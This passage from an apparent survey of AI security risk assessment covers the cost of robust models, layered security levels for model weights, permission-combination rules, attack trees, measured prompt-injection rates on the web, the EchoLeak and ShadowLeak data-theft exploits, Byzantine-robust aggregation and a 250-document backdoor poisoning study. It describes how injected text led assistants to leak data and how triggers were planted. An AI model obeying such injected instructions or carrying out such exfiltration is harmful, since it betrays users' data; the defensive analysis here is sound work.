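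Researchers rarely measured the money and effort involved. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning, from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none took account of human effort. Attack papers usually counted queries, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team was the first to submit and the winning team was the last, so an attacker short of time might prefer the method that takes more queries.

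*How (not) to hack AI?*, a talk at a 2025 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, extends the complaint to language models. People can easily write jailbreaks by hand, yet a disproportionate share of the literature covers attacks that use advanced optimisation. Researchers have mostly ignored attackers who work on a model over several turns of conversation, although such attackers are very common. The talk accepts that assuming a worst-case attacker is sometimes appropriate. It criticises early threat models of agent hijacking but considers more recent benchmarks better.

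Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turn the argument about costs into a formula. A company can use a normal model with accuracy $A$, or a robust one, trained to resist attacks, with a lower accuracy $A-z$. A fraction $p$ of all inputs are attacks. Every attack on the normal model succeeds, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets ordinary inputs wrong. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. Ignoring the cost of training, the two models are equally expensive when

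$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a\,p = \bigl(c_n(1-p) + c_a\,p\bigr)(1-A+z)$$

Solving for $z$ gives the largest loss of accuracy the company should accept in exchange for robustness:

$$z = \frac{c_a\,p\,A}{c_n(1-p)+c_a\,p}$$

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this reduces to $z = pA$. Raff and colleagues give the example of a normal model that is 95% accurate when 1% of its inputs are attacks. Then $z$ is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. Out of 10,000 inputs, the normal model gets 495 of the 9,900 ordinary ones wrong and fails on all 100 attacks, for a total of 595 errors. A robust model with 94.05% accuracy also makes 595. With 93% accuracy it would make 700, and the company would do better to use the normal model. Robust training can also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, which makes the robust model even harder to justify.

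On this basis they advise most companies against building robust models, and the peer-reviewed 2025 version repeats the advice. But they acknowledge that the two kinds of error often differ in cost. A lender can often recover a loan it approved by mistake, but perhaps not if a fraudster has moved the money to an uncooperative country. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the robust model in the example is worth having at any accuracy above 86.3%. If it costs a hundred times as much, that threshold falls to 47.3%.

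The formula also requires a value for $p$, which is hard to estimate if attacks go undetected. That value may also rise, because a company that leaves itself open to attack may attract more attackers. If the share of attacks in the equal-cost example rose from 1% to 10%, a robust model would need only 85.5% accuracy.

An engineer can calculate a maximum loss without knowing $p$, but the company must still decide whether enforcing that limit is worthwhile. A reference monitor takes time to build, may block legitimate actions, and uses money that could be spent teaching staff to recognise false invoices. The complaint about misdirected effort therefore applies to containment designs as well as to white-box research. However, a single containment control can limit harm from several causes, including the model's own mistakes, and the company can count all of these benefits when deciding whether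 to build it.

Raff and colleagues also prefer controls outside the model when available. They call an attack "solvable" if a company can deal with it by existing means, without a robust model. For instance, they suggest using cryptographic signatures against poisoned training data, to check whether anyone has altered the data since a trusted person signed it.

### Claims that no observation can refute

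Unnecessary defences can persist because nobody can show that they are unnecessary. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that one successful attack shows a system to be insecure, but no observation shows it to be secure, because the attack may not have come yet. To refute a claim that a measure is necessary for security, a critic would have to show that a system without it is secure, which no observation can do. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that does not refute the claim that someone will eventually guess it.

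New attacks can therefore add measures to the list of those considered necessary, but no observation can remove one. Using a different password for every account is sufficient to stop a breach at one from spreading to the others. But someone who treats this as necessary, and has 100 accounts with random passwords of moderate strength, has to memorise the equivalent of the first 1,362 digits of π.

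Herley's argument does not apply to claims that a measure is sufficient, including risk bounds, because one successful attack refutes them. If an engineer says that nobody can take more than €2,000 through the payment tool before the user switches it off, a theft of €2,001 proves the engineer wrong. The argument does apply to the claim that every agent without a reference monitor is insecure, because no number of trouble-free years without one would refute it. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) similarly proposes that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as scientific theories do.

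Herley's criticism applies more to the assumption of full compromise than to the bound itself. A security proof depends on assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do. If the analyst wrongly assumes that nobody can tamper with the monitor, a successful attack will reveal the mistake, but no observation will reveal a wrong assumption that attackers can control everything the model writes, so the company will keep protections it doesn't need. Herley worries less about work done once, such as formally verifying a design, than about work that recurs. By that standard, it takes better evidence to justify a monitor that asks the user to confirm twenty actions a day than to justify a proof that someone has to write only once.

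His remedy is to state the conditions under which a measure should make an observable difference. For example, an engineer could predict that assistants with the payment cap will lose less money than those without it when both obey an injected instruction to pay a thief, and an experiment could prove this wrong.

Herley also explains why a useful defence might show no effect, which weakens the critics' argument from the lack of recorded attacks. Lifeboats help passengers only if the ship sinks. Attackers may be using an easier route for now. And if an attack affects one user in a million each year, measuring the benefit of a defence would probably require several years of data on millions of users.

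### A count of attack and defence papers

In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) looked for signs of misallocation in published research by classifying the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy. After removing duplicates, Zhang found 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. For 15 other surveys, the average ratio was 2.15 to 1. Among the papers cited in the 16 reviews, attack papers outnumbered defence papers by a much wider margin in security conferences and journals (189 to 90) than in AI ones (332 to 297).

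Reviewers' unequal standards for attack and defence papers may be part of the reason. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to work on many models and against attackers who adapt. Eykholt and colleagues had already complained that reviewers demand nearly perfect defences but accept implausible attacks.

The overall ratio of attack papers to defence papers depends heavily on which reviews are included. One review, on black-box attacks, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. Another, on proofs that a classifier will withstand certain changes to its input, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Adding up Zhang's figures for all 16 reviews, without removing duplicates, gives a ratio of 1.40 to 1. Leaving out the review of black-box attacks lowers it to 1.10, and leaving out the one on proofs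 instead raises it to 1.92.

Even a more stable ratio would not show that effort is misdirected. Citations don't measure money or working hours, and companies may keep their defences secret. Zhang does not argue that the numbers should be equal, and accepts that attack research may reasonably come first where threats are still poorly understood. Zhang also considers that the main obstacle may be turning published defences into working products.

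The count also doesn't separate realistic attackers from unrealistic ones. A defence against an attack nobody would attempt counts as defence, and a demonstration of a method criminals already use counts as attack. To test the critics' claim, someone would have to sort the papers by threat model and compare the result with the attacks companies suffer.

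## The case for matching the assumed attacker to the asset

Engineers can assume different attackers for different components. A company might plan for a foreign intelligence service to take over the server that holds its model weights, but only for an ordinary thief on the server that holds its press releases. On this intermediate view, engineers assume full compromise where an asset's value or a dangerous combination of permissions warrants it, and rank the remaining threats by likelihood and impact. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends safeguards in proportion to risk at each phase of an AI system's life.

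### Five levels of security for model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, sorts attackers into five groups by resources and skill and defines a security level for each, from SL1 to SL5. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below. The report doesn't use the term "full compromise", but its requirements imply which components a defender should assume are compromised.

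| Level | Attackers the system should usually stop | What the defender presumes lost |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who attack at random | No particular part |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | No particular part; the threat model leaves out insiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Any single employee or employee's device; either of two security layers |
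| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Software and general-purpose hardware at critical points; any three of four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Any seven of eight layers |

RAND wants the security team to believe that each layer would hold even if an attacker had completely undermined all the others. Testers attack each layer separately, and if any layer fails, the whole system fails. An engineer who reviews one layer of an SL5 system must therefore assume that the attacker controls the other seven. The extra layers are there because states may hold many zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

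Confidence in a layer depends on expert judgement, but one SL4 measure sets a numerical limit. Hardware must restrict the data leaving a protected machine or data centre each year to a small share of the weights' size, and RAND suggests 5%. For a 1 TB model, that is 50 GB a year, so stealing a full copy would take 20 years. RAND warns that a compressed or partial copy may be good enough for a thief, and advises assuming that a tenth of the data or less would be enough, which would take two years at most to steal.

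The company in the earlier example sends out 1,000 GB of replies a day. If it served everyone from one protected site, it would use up that annual allowance in 72 minutes. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with ordinary business, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly damage business.

To decide which measures belong at which level, RAND listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from social engineering to a military takeover. It asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each would be for each group of attackers. A measure against an attack generally belongs at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that attack. Eight attacks scored 1 for the three weaker groups and higher for at least one of the stronger two, so a company that only needs to stop criminals can leave out defenses against them.

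RAND does not say which level any particular model needs. It also considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first revision of a standard for that level. They want the standard to be specific to AI data centres and to reduce developers' productivity as little as possible.

The right measures also depend on the kind of asset. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapts the five levels to the ideas behind a model and lists 44 ways of stealing them. Somebody can read such an idea off a screen or pass it on in a short conversation, so a cap on outgoing data that delays the theft of a terabyte for years would barely protect it.

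### Dangerous combinations of permissions

An agent's permissions can be dangerous in combination even if each is harmless alone. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three that let an attacker steal data when one agent has them all: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside.

The mail assistant has all three, because it holds the account number, reads messages from strangers and can fetch web pages. Removing any one of them prevents the attack. The engineer could keep the account number away from the model, let the model read only mail from known senders, or remove the fetching tool and every other way of sending data out, including pictures in the assistant's replies.

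Willison distrusts products that promise to detect 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security.

Companies have usually fixed these flaws in their own products by blocking the route by which data could leave. They can't do this for users who combine tools from several suppliers, which the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models, encourages. Even a single tool can supply the whole trifecta. One for the code-hosting site GitHub could read public reports that anyone may file, open private code, and publish proposed changes containing what it had read.

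Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this warning into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change something or communicate externally.

The third property is broader than Willison's because it also covers actions that change something even if no data leaves, such as paying an invoice or deleting a file. The mail assistant with its payment tool has all three properties, and the engineer could make it comply with the rule in three ways.

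| Properties kept | Change to the mail assistant | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | It reads only messages from people the user trusts | Summaries of strangers' mail |
| A and C | It runs without the user's mailbox, account number or bank access | Nearly everything; Meta suggests this for test environments |
| A and B | It fetches no pages, and it sends mail or money only to trusted recipients or after the user approves | Most of its ability to act alone |

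An agent can also change configuration during a session. In Meta's example, an agent browses the web, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. As with Dongol's Middle Fence, the switch is safe only if the agent starts with nothing private in its memory.

The Rule of Two treats the model as compromised only after it has read untrusted text. In the first configuration, the assistant can read the whole mailbox and make payments, and nothing would limit the damage from a backdoor in the model or a hostile message sent from a friend's stolen account. The rule also treats a payment tool capped at €5 the same as one capped at €5,000. An assistant without access to private data could still obey an instruction to send fraudulent mail to strangers. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't address spam, agents' own mistakes or users who approve a warning without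 reading it, and says developers should use it alongside least privilege and other protections.

### Treating an agent like a member of staff

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that the most effective injections now resemble social engineering. One example, which outside researchers reported in 2025, is a polite email about a company restructuring. After mentioning a recent meeting and listing some ordinary tasks, it says that the reader's assistant is fully authorised to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system", which belongs to the attacker. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails about the process for new employees.

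A filter that scans for suspicious commands will usually miss such a message. To catch it, the filter would have to detect the writer's lie, often without the context needed to do so.

OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer service clerk who can issue refunds. The clerk's employer expects some customers to lie about missing parcels or make threats, and expects the clerk to be fooled sometimes. So it has a computer system cap the refund each customer can receive. OpenAI bases its advice to limit the damage from successful attacks on this comparison, and suggests choosing the limits by asking what controls a human in the same job would have.

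ChatGPT has a control of this kind called Safe Url, which is meant to detect when the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. When it does, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the assistant to find another way. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of fail earlier, because the model's training makes it refuse.

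The comparison with human staff supports matching controls to the job, since an employer gives a refund clerk a lower limit than a finance director. But staff differ from one another, and a clerk who has been cheated once may recognise the trick next time. Copies of an AI assistant share the same weaknesses, so a message that fools one can fool thousands before anybody notices. A limit that is adequate for a clerk may be too high for an assistant unless the company also caps the total across all copies.

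### Scoring whole attack paths

Once a company has dealt with its most valuable assets and most dangerous combinations of permissions, it still has a long list of lesser threats to rank. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) rank threats with attack-defence trees in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*. The root of each tree is something an attacker wants, such as a patient's records, and the branches are ways of getting it. An OR node needs only one of its branches to succeed, an AND node needs all of them, and a sequential AND needs all of them in a fixed order. Each path runs from a precondition (the attacker gets access to the channel that feeds the model) to an execution step (the attacker injects a prompt). The analyst judges the harm once, for the goal at the root, rather than for each step.

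To score the steps, Nagaraja and Bahsi use CVSS, the security industry's standard system for rating software flaws. Version 3.1 calculates how easy a flaw is to exploit as

$$E = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

The four factors represent how remotely an attacker can work, how simple the attack is, how few privileges it needs, and whether a user has to act. A simple attack that works over the internet without an account or any help from the user scores 3.9, the maximum. If a defence makes the attack complicated, $AC$ falls from 0.77 to 0.44 and the score falls to 2.2. Nagaraja and Bahsi model defences as changes to these factors, then compare sets of defences by their cost and by how much they lower the score of a whole path.

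The case study is a hospital assistant that could give dangerous advice, leak records or stop working. Ordinary hacking, attacks on the model and prompt injection often combined into a few main paths that passed through the same points, so a control at a shared point could weaken several attacks. But some of the scores are assumptions, because certain attacks on language models don't correspond to any catalogued software flaw.

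A tree for the mail assistant can be small. The one below uses invented probabilities instead of CVSS scores because probabilities are easier to combine.

```
Attacker learns the account number
  OR  Injection, in this order:
        1. Hostile text reaches the model
             OR  by email              90%
             OR  through a web page    10%
        2. The model obeys it           5%
        3. The fetching tool sends
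           the number out             100%
  OR  Attacker steals the user's
      password and looks it up          2%
```

The email path succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.05 × 1, or 4.5%. The engineer has the resources to add either a filter that stops 80% of hostile emails or a rule that lets the tool fetch pages only from approved sites.

| Path | No defence | Email filter | Approved sites only | Email filter, after the attacker adapts |
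|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 4.5% | 0.9% | 0% | 45% |
| Web page | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0% | 5% |
| Stolen password | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

With the filter in place, a stolen password becomes the most likely path, so it would make sense for the engineer to spend the next part of the budget on login security. The last column shows what happens if an attacker then finds wording that the filter never catches and the model obeys half the time. Email becomes the main danger again, and a greater one than before. The rule about approved sites would have blocked that attack too, because both injection paths need the fetching tool. The rule's 0% depends on the monitor working, the attacker being unable to read data sent to an approved site, and the tree including every way the number could leave.

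### Compromise rates in OpenClaw

An analyst can also measure how often attacks succeed instead of estimating it. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*, did so for OpenClaw, a system that people run on their own machines and in which several agents can propose commands for the computer to carry out. They rate an attacker from 0 to 1 on each of four kinds of access: reaching the system over a network ($N$), shaping the messages its agents read ($P$), influencing its add-on skills ($S$), and using the machine itself ($L$). A weighted sum gives the attacker's overall strength:

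$$\|A\| = \omega_N N + \omega_P P + \omega_S S + \omega_L L$$

The weights reflect the priorities of a typical business, and Jamshidi and colleagues fixed them before the experiments. For a given system and attacker, they then calculate the risk $F(m)$ with each language model $m$ and report both the average and the worst case:

$$\overline{F} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M} F(m), \qquad F^{\max} = \max_{m \in M} F(m)$$

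Here, "worst case" means the weakest of the three models tested (GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4-Maverick), not the worst thing a compromised model could do.

With one agent, the probability of compromise was 0.24. With seven agents, and a rule that the system acts if any one of them proposes an action, it was 0.86. The models were no weaker than before, but the attacker had seven chances to fool one. Seven independent chances of 0.24 would give almost the same result:

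$$1 - (1-0.24)^7 \approx 0.85$$

If the system required four of the seven agents to agree, the probability would fall to about 6%, again assuming the agents fail independently. But agents that run on the same model and read the same message may well fail together, and an attacker would look for a message that makes them do so. The vote would then add little protection.

Jamshidi and colleagues also measured how much authority the system gained without anyone intending it. Their score for authority counts the credentials within reach, $C$, and the kinds of action available, $A$:

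$$\mathrm{Priv} = \alpha\,|C| + \beta \log(|A|+1)$$

Each extra password or key adds the same amount, while each extra kind of action adds less than the one before. Prompt injection raised the average unintended gain from 0.03 to 0.21. Policy checks and execution filters lowered the probability of compromise by 0.10 but made the agents slightly less useful. These figures suggest that a company choosing between these controls and a different rule for combining proposals should look at the rule first.

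### Guesses and remote threats

Supporters of assuming full compromise object that a ranking depends on its probabilities, which attackers can change. Jamshidi and colleagues used attacks that they had fixed in advance, so the 0.24 figure doesn't measure what an attacker could achieve after studying the system. Nasr and colleagues' attack on MELON succeeded more often once the attacking model knew how the defence worked. Estimates for state attackers are even less reliable. RAND notes that most advanced intruders go undetected for years, so a count of known attacks will be too low. Cost estimates can also mislead, because a state can cheaply reuse a tool it has already built.

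One response is to score the defences rather than the attackers. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) rate each control from 0 to 3 on evidence that an auditor can inspect, such as configuration files and scan reports. Fixed rules convert these ratings into a score, also from 0 to 3, for how feasible each known attack technique is. Huang and colleagues assume that an attacker with the necessary access can try as often as they like, so nobody has to estimate the number of attempts. They also proved that raising a control's rating never raises an attack's feasibility score.

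The method was tested on five open-source AI projects by setting some of the controls to the top rating. In one project, KServe, the number of techniques with the lowest feasibility rose from 2 to 9, but the worst-case risk did not change because it depended on controls that were still missing. A company that reported only the average would have missed this. The scores make the ranking consistent, but they cover only known techniques and don't account for attackers who adapt, so it isn't safe to assume that a low-ranked attack won't happen.

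The tree suggests another reply, that a company doesn't always need good probability estimates to choose well. Restricting the fetching tool was the better choice against injection both before and after the attacker adapted. Bad estimates do the most damage when a company uses them to decide that a component needs no containment.

People who consider extreme attackers unrealistic worry instead that a graded scheme can still require heavy spending on unlikely threats. RAND's method adds a security measure whenever an attack scores above the minimum for the relevant group, however rarely anyone attempts that attack. SL3 combines the measures needed against outside criminals with those needed against insiders, so a company worried about only one of these groups pays for both. SL4 calls for a security team of about 100 people with the power to veto product decisions. The experts RAND consulted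 disagreed about whether such spending was necessary or sufficient. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states.

To set priorities, RAND generally advises companies to have mature versions of one security level's controls before investing in the next, so they spend on passwords, software updates and email security before special hardware. But a company that needs a high level within a few years may have to start early on measures that take a long time to build.

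Someone also has to keep the grades up to date, because a user can complete the lethal trifecta in a few seconds by connecting one more tool to the mail assistant. An engineer who assumed a weak attacker because the assistant could only read mail may never hear about the change.

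## How much access real attackers get

Critics of full-compromise analysis say that real attackers rarely control much of an AI system. Researchers can check part of this claim for prompt injection, because a stranger who wants to reach many AI agents at once can put instructions on a web page, where anyone can look for them. Two groups published such searches in 2026, and both found many instructions, written with little skill.

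### Instructions on web pages

In April 2026 Google reported on a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots each hold two to three billion web pages. Researchers first picked out pages containing well-known phrases such as "if you are an AI". They then used Google's Gemini model to assess whether each suspicious passage fitted the text around it, and people checked the results. The researchers needed these extra steps because most matches came from articles and teaching material about prompt injection.

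Many of the genuine instructions were pranks, such as telling AI assistants to change their tone. Some site owners asked for extra context in AI summaries, promoted their own businesses, or tried to keep AI systems away. One sent AI systems to a page that never finishes loading. A few instructions were meant to steal data or delete the reader's files, but most looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google did not see significant use of the stronger data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025.

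Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the number of cases. At that rate, the number would about triple in a year, though three months is a short period for projecting a trend.

In the same week, the security company Forcepoint reported something closer to ordinary crime. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes a page with a complete PayPal transaction and step-by-step instructions for any agent able to make payments, such as the mail assistant with its payment tool. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint took the repeated wording on several sites as a sign of organised tools.

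Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, provide the counts that Google left out. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, for 3,963 phrases and reviewed the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. They found another 3,312 through Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet-connected machines, for a total of 15,387.

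Site operators put 81% of the Common Crawl injections on their own pages. Another 18% were in material that platforms publish for other people, such as job advertisements. Only 220, just under 2%, were in comments and similar contributions, which let a stranger reach the readers of someone else's site.

Khodayari and colleagues also sorted all 15,387 injections by apparent aim. Some appear in more than one row.

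| Apparent aim | Injections | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | Return random numbers |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | Do not train on this content |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | Include a set phrase in a job application |
| Override earlier instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | Ignore them and do something else |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | Give only a positive review |
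| Steal data | 13 | Reveal the system prompt |

Of the 13 attempts at theft, nine asked for the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and only four for secrets such as access keys. The people who write these injections seldom seem to revise them. 54 templates account for 95% of the injections. The Internet Archive had copies of some of the Common Crawl pages from a year earlier, and 66% of those pages already contained an injection then.

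Khodayari and colleagues tested whether such text works by taking 100 different injections and asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four formats, which made 5,200 runs.

| Format | Model followed the injection | Run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with all markup removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
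| HTML, the page's source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response, including the server's headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

About 87% of the injections were invisible to human readers. A model that reads the source code can see that a passage is hidden, but in plain text the passage looks like any other sentence. The HTML and raw formats also produced long inputs that some models could not process, which lowers the rates for those formats in the table. Leaving out the failed runs raises the HTML rate only to about 1.4%, still well below the rate for plain text. This correction may be too small, because the smallest models had the most trouble with long inputs and were also the most likely to follow injections. Models with up to 8 billion parameters followed 8% of the injections in plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. In six runs, a model warned about the injection but still followed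 it.

These rates are far below the 90% or more that Nasr and colleagues achieved against several defences when they could refine an attack over hundreds of tries. The typical site owner writes a single line aimed at every AI system that might visit, and never learns the result. Khodayari and colleagues tested only summaries, so their figures don't show how often an agent with tools would have acted on the text.

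A site owner can get some feedback, though. The injections included 598 traps, which are instructions meant to make an AI visitor reveal itself, for example by contacting an outside address. One is an instruction to include the name of the visitor's model. Site owners use these traps to detect bots, but a thief could use the same method to learn which models read a page and which wordings they follow. Forcepoint suspected that one widely copied instruction was a test of this kind.

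### One email to Copilot

The two searches used the same archive and similar lists of phrases, so they have the same gaps. Common Crawl skips pages that require a login, which excludes most social media, and it contains no private email or documents. A site can also show hostile instructions only to AI agents while showing the archive's crawler an ordinary page. Phrase lists miss unusual wordings, and the text search by Khodayari and colleagues could not find instructions inside pictures. Targeted attacks are the most serious omission, because an attacker who wants one company's files has no reason to post the attack publicly. The searches also don't cover harm that agents cause with no attacker involved.

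EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's mail and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from Copilot by sending the employee one email. According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), the attacker needed neither an account at the company nor a way to put questions to its Copilot. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything, but did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the message. The attacker could make this likely by writing about things employees often ask about, such as the rules on leave (SecurityWeek, *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*).

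The email read like a request to its human recipient and did not mention AI, so the searches for stock phrases would probably have missed it even if it had been on a public page. Once Copilot retrieved the email, the hidden data went out in the web address of a picture, which the app loaded automatically. Microsoft allowed pictures only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address on request.

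The attacker therefore had very limited access to Copilot's input and no control over its weights or the employee's question. Yet for stealing data, Copilot's output was much like what a fully compromised model would have written. An analyst who assumed full compromise would not have needed to foresee the email. They would have asked where data could go from a reply written by an attacker, and a complete answer would have included the Teams service.

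Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published the details in June, and reported no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, but "real-world" refers to the product, since nobody has documented a theft. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists CVSS scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database, which rate the flaw's severity, not the number of victims.

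A victim would have had trouble noticing the theft. The email included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, and the employee saw only what looked like a broken picture. Microsoft runs the service and was better placed to look for signs of misuse, so its statement is stronger evidence than a lack of customer complaints.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when it was connected to a user's Gmail. The stolen data left from the service's computers, so it might never have appeared in the user's browser or an employer's network monitoring. The researchers who found the attack reported that it worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

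Attackers can also practise. Many companies in the survey by Grosse and colleagues gave outsiders no way to query their models, but that is less of an obstacle when the target uses a commercial assistant. Someone who wants to attack one company's Copilot can buy a subscription and test their emails on their own account.

### Compromised participants in training

Attackers can also interfere during training. In federated learning, many participants, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, every participant uses its own data to calculate an update, which is a list of adjustments to the model's parameters. A central server combines the updates and applies them to the model.

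Researchers call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything, so a Byzantine threat model assumes that $f$ of the $n$ participants are fully compromised. Robust aggregation is any method of combining updates that limits the damage these $f$ participants can do.

An ordinary average doesn't limit it. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) proves that one Byzantine participant is enough to defeat any method that adds up the updates with fixed weights. Suppose that four honest participants send the single numbers 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, and that a fifth wants the average to be −10. The honest numbers add up to 4.3, so the attacker sends

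$$5 \times (-10) - 4.3 = -54.3$$

and gets exactly the result they want.

The same paper proposes Krum, which uses the one update that lies closest to its neighbours. Krum gives each update $x_i$ a score, the sum of its squared distances from the $n-f-2$ updates nearest to it:

$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of those nearest updates. The server applies the update with the lowest score. When one of five participants is compromised, each score uses two neighbours.

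| Update | Nearest two | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 1.3 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.13 |
| −54.3 | 0.9 and 1.0 | About 6,105 |

Krum selects 1.0. An attacker can get an update selected only if it is close to the honest ones, which limits the damage it can do.

The guarantee requires $2f+2<n$, so Krum can tolerate up to 3 compromised participants out of 10, or 48 out of 100. Under this condition, at least two of the neighbours that count towards a compromised participant's score must be honest.

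*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) states how far a slightly adapted version of Krum can go wrong. Write $K$ for the update that the server chooses, $H$ for the honest participants and $\bar{x}_H$ for the average of their updates. Then, whatever the others send,

$$\lVert K - \bar{x}_H \rVert^2 \;\le\; 6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)\cdot \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i \in H} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}_H \rVert^2$$

This is a risk bound for one round of training. The last part measures how much the honest participants disagree with each other, and the error can be at most that disagreement multiplied by the factor in front. With 100 participants, the factor is about 6.1 if one is compromised, 6.75 if ten are, 18 if forty are and 78 if forty-eight are.

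The bound is of little use if honest participants' updates differ widely, as they might among hospitals with very different patients. The original proof that Krum resists Byzantine participants also assumes that honest updates are fairly consistent. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives a condition under which, with 10 compromised participants out of 100, the variance of an honest update must be less than about 1/431 of the squared length of the average honest update. This is harder to satisfy late in training, when the model needs only small adjustments. The bound also limits only how far each step can stray, so an attacker who stays within it may still be able to teach the model something over many rounds.

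Engineers often prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the best-scoring updates. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof of its robustness in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. They show that its bounds are never worse than Krum's and are better in realistic conditions.

*Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) argues that studies of poisoning set $f$ too high, because attackers control a far smaller share of the participants in production federated learning than those studies assume. An attacker who takes over one hospital in a group of ten has 10% of the participants, but would need to take over 100,000 phones to have the same share of a service with a million. An attacker with 1,000 phones, already a large operation, would have 0.1%, and the factor in Krum's bound would be 6.006 instead of 6. A method designed to survive 40% would protect such a service against an attacker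 it is very unlikely to face.

### 250 poisoned documents

The objection about shares assumes that an attacker's influence depends on their share of the whole, which turned out to be a poor assumption for the text that language models learn from. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can add a fixed number of documents to a model's training data. The attacker wants to plant a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appears in its input, but behave normally otherwise.

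Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then random tokens. They measured how much less predictable a model's writing became after the trigger, on a scale where a rise of 50 means noticeable damage.

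The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, and the rise was above 200 by the end of training. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but that did not dilute the effect. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

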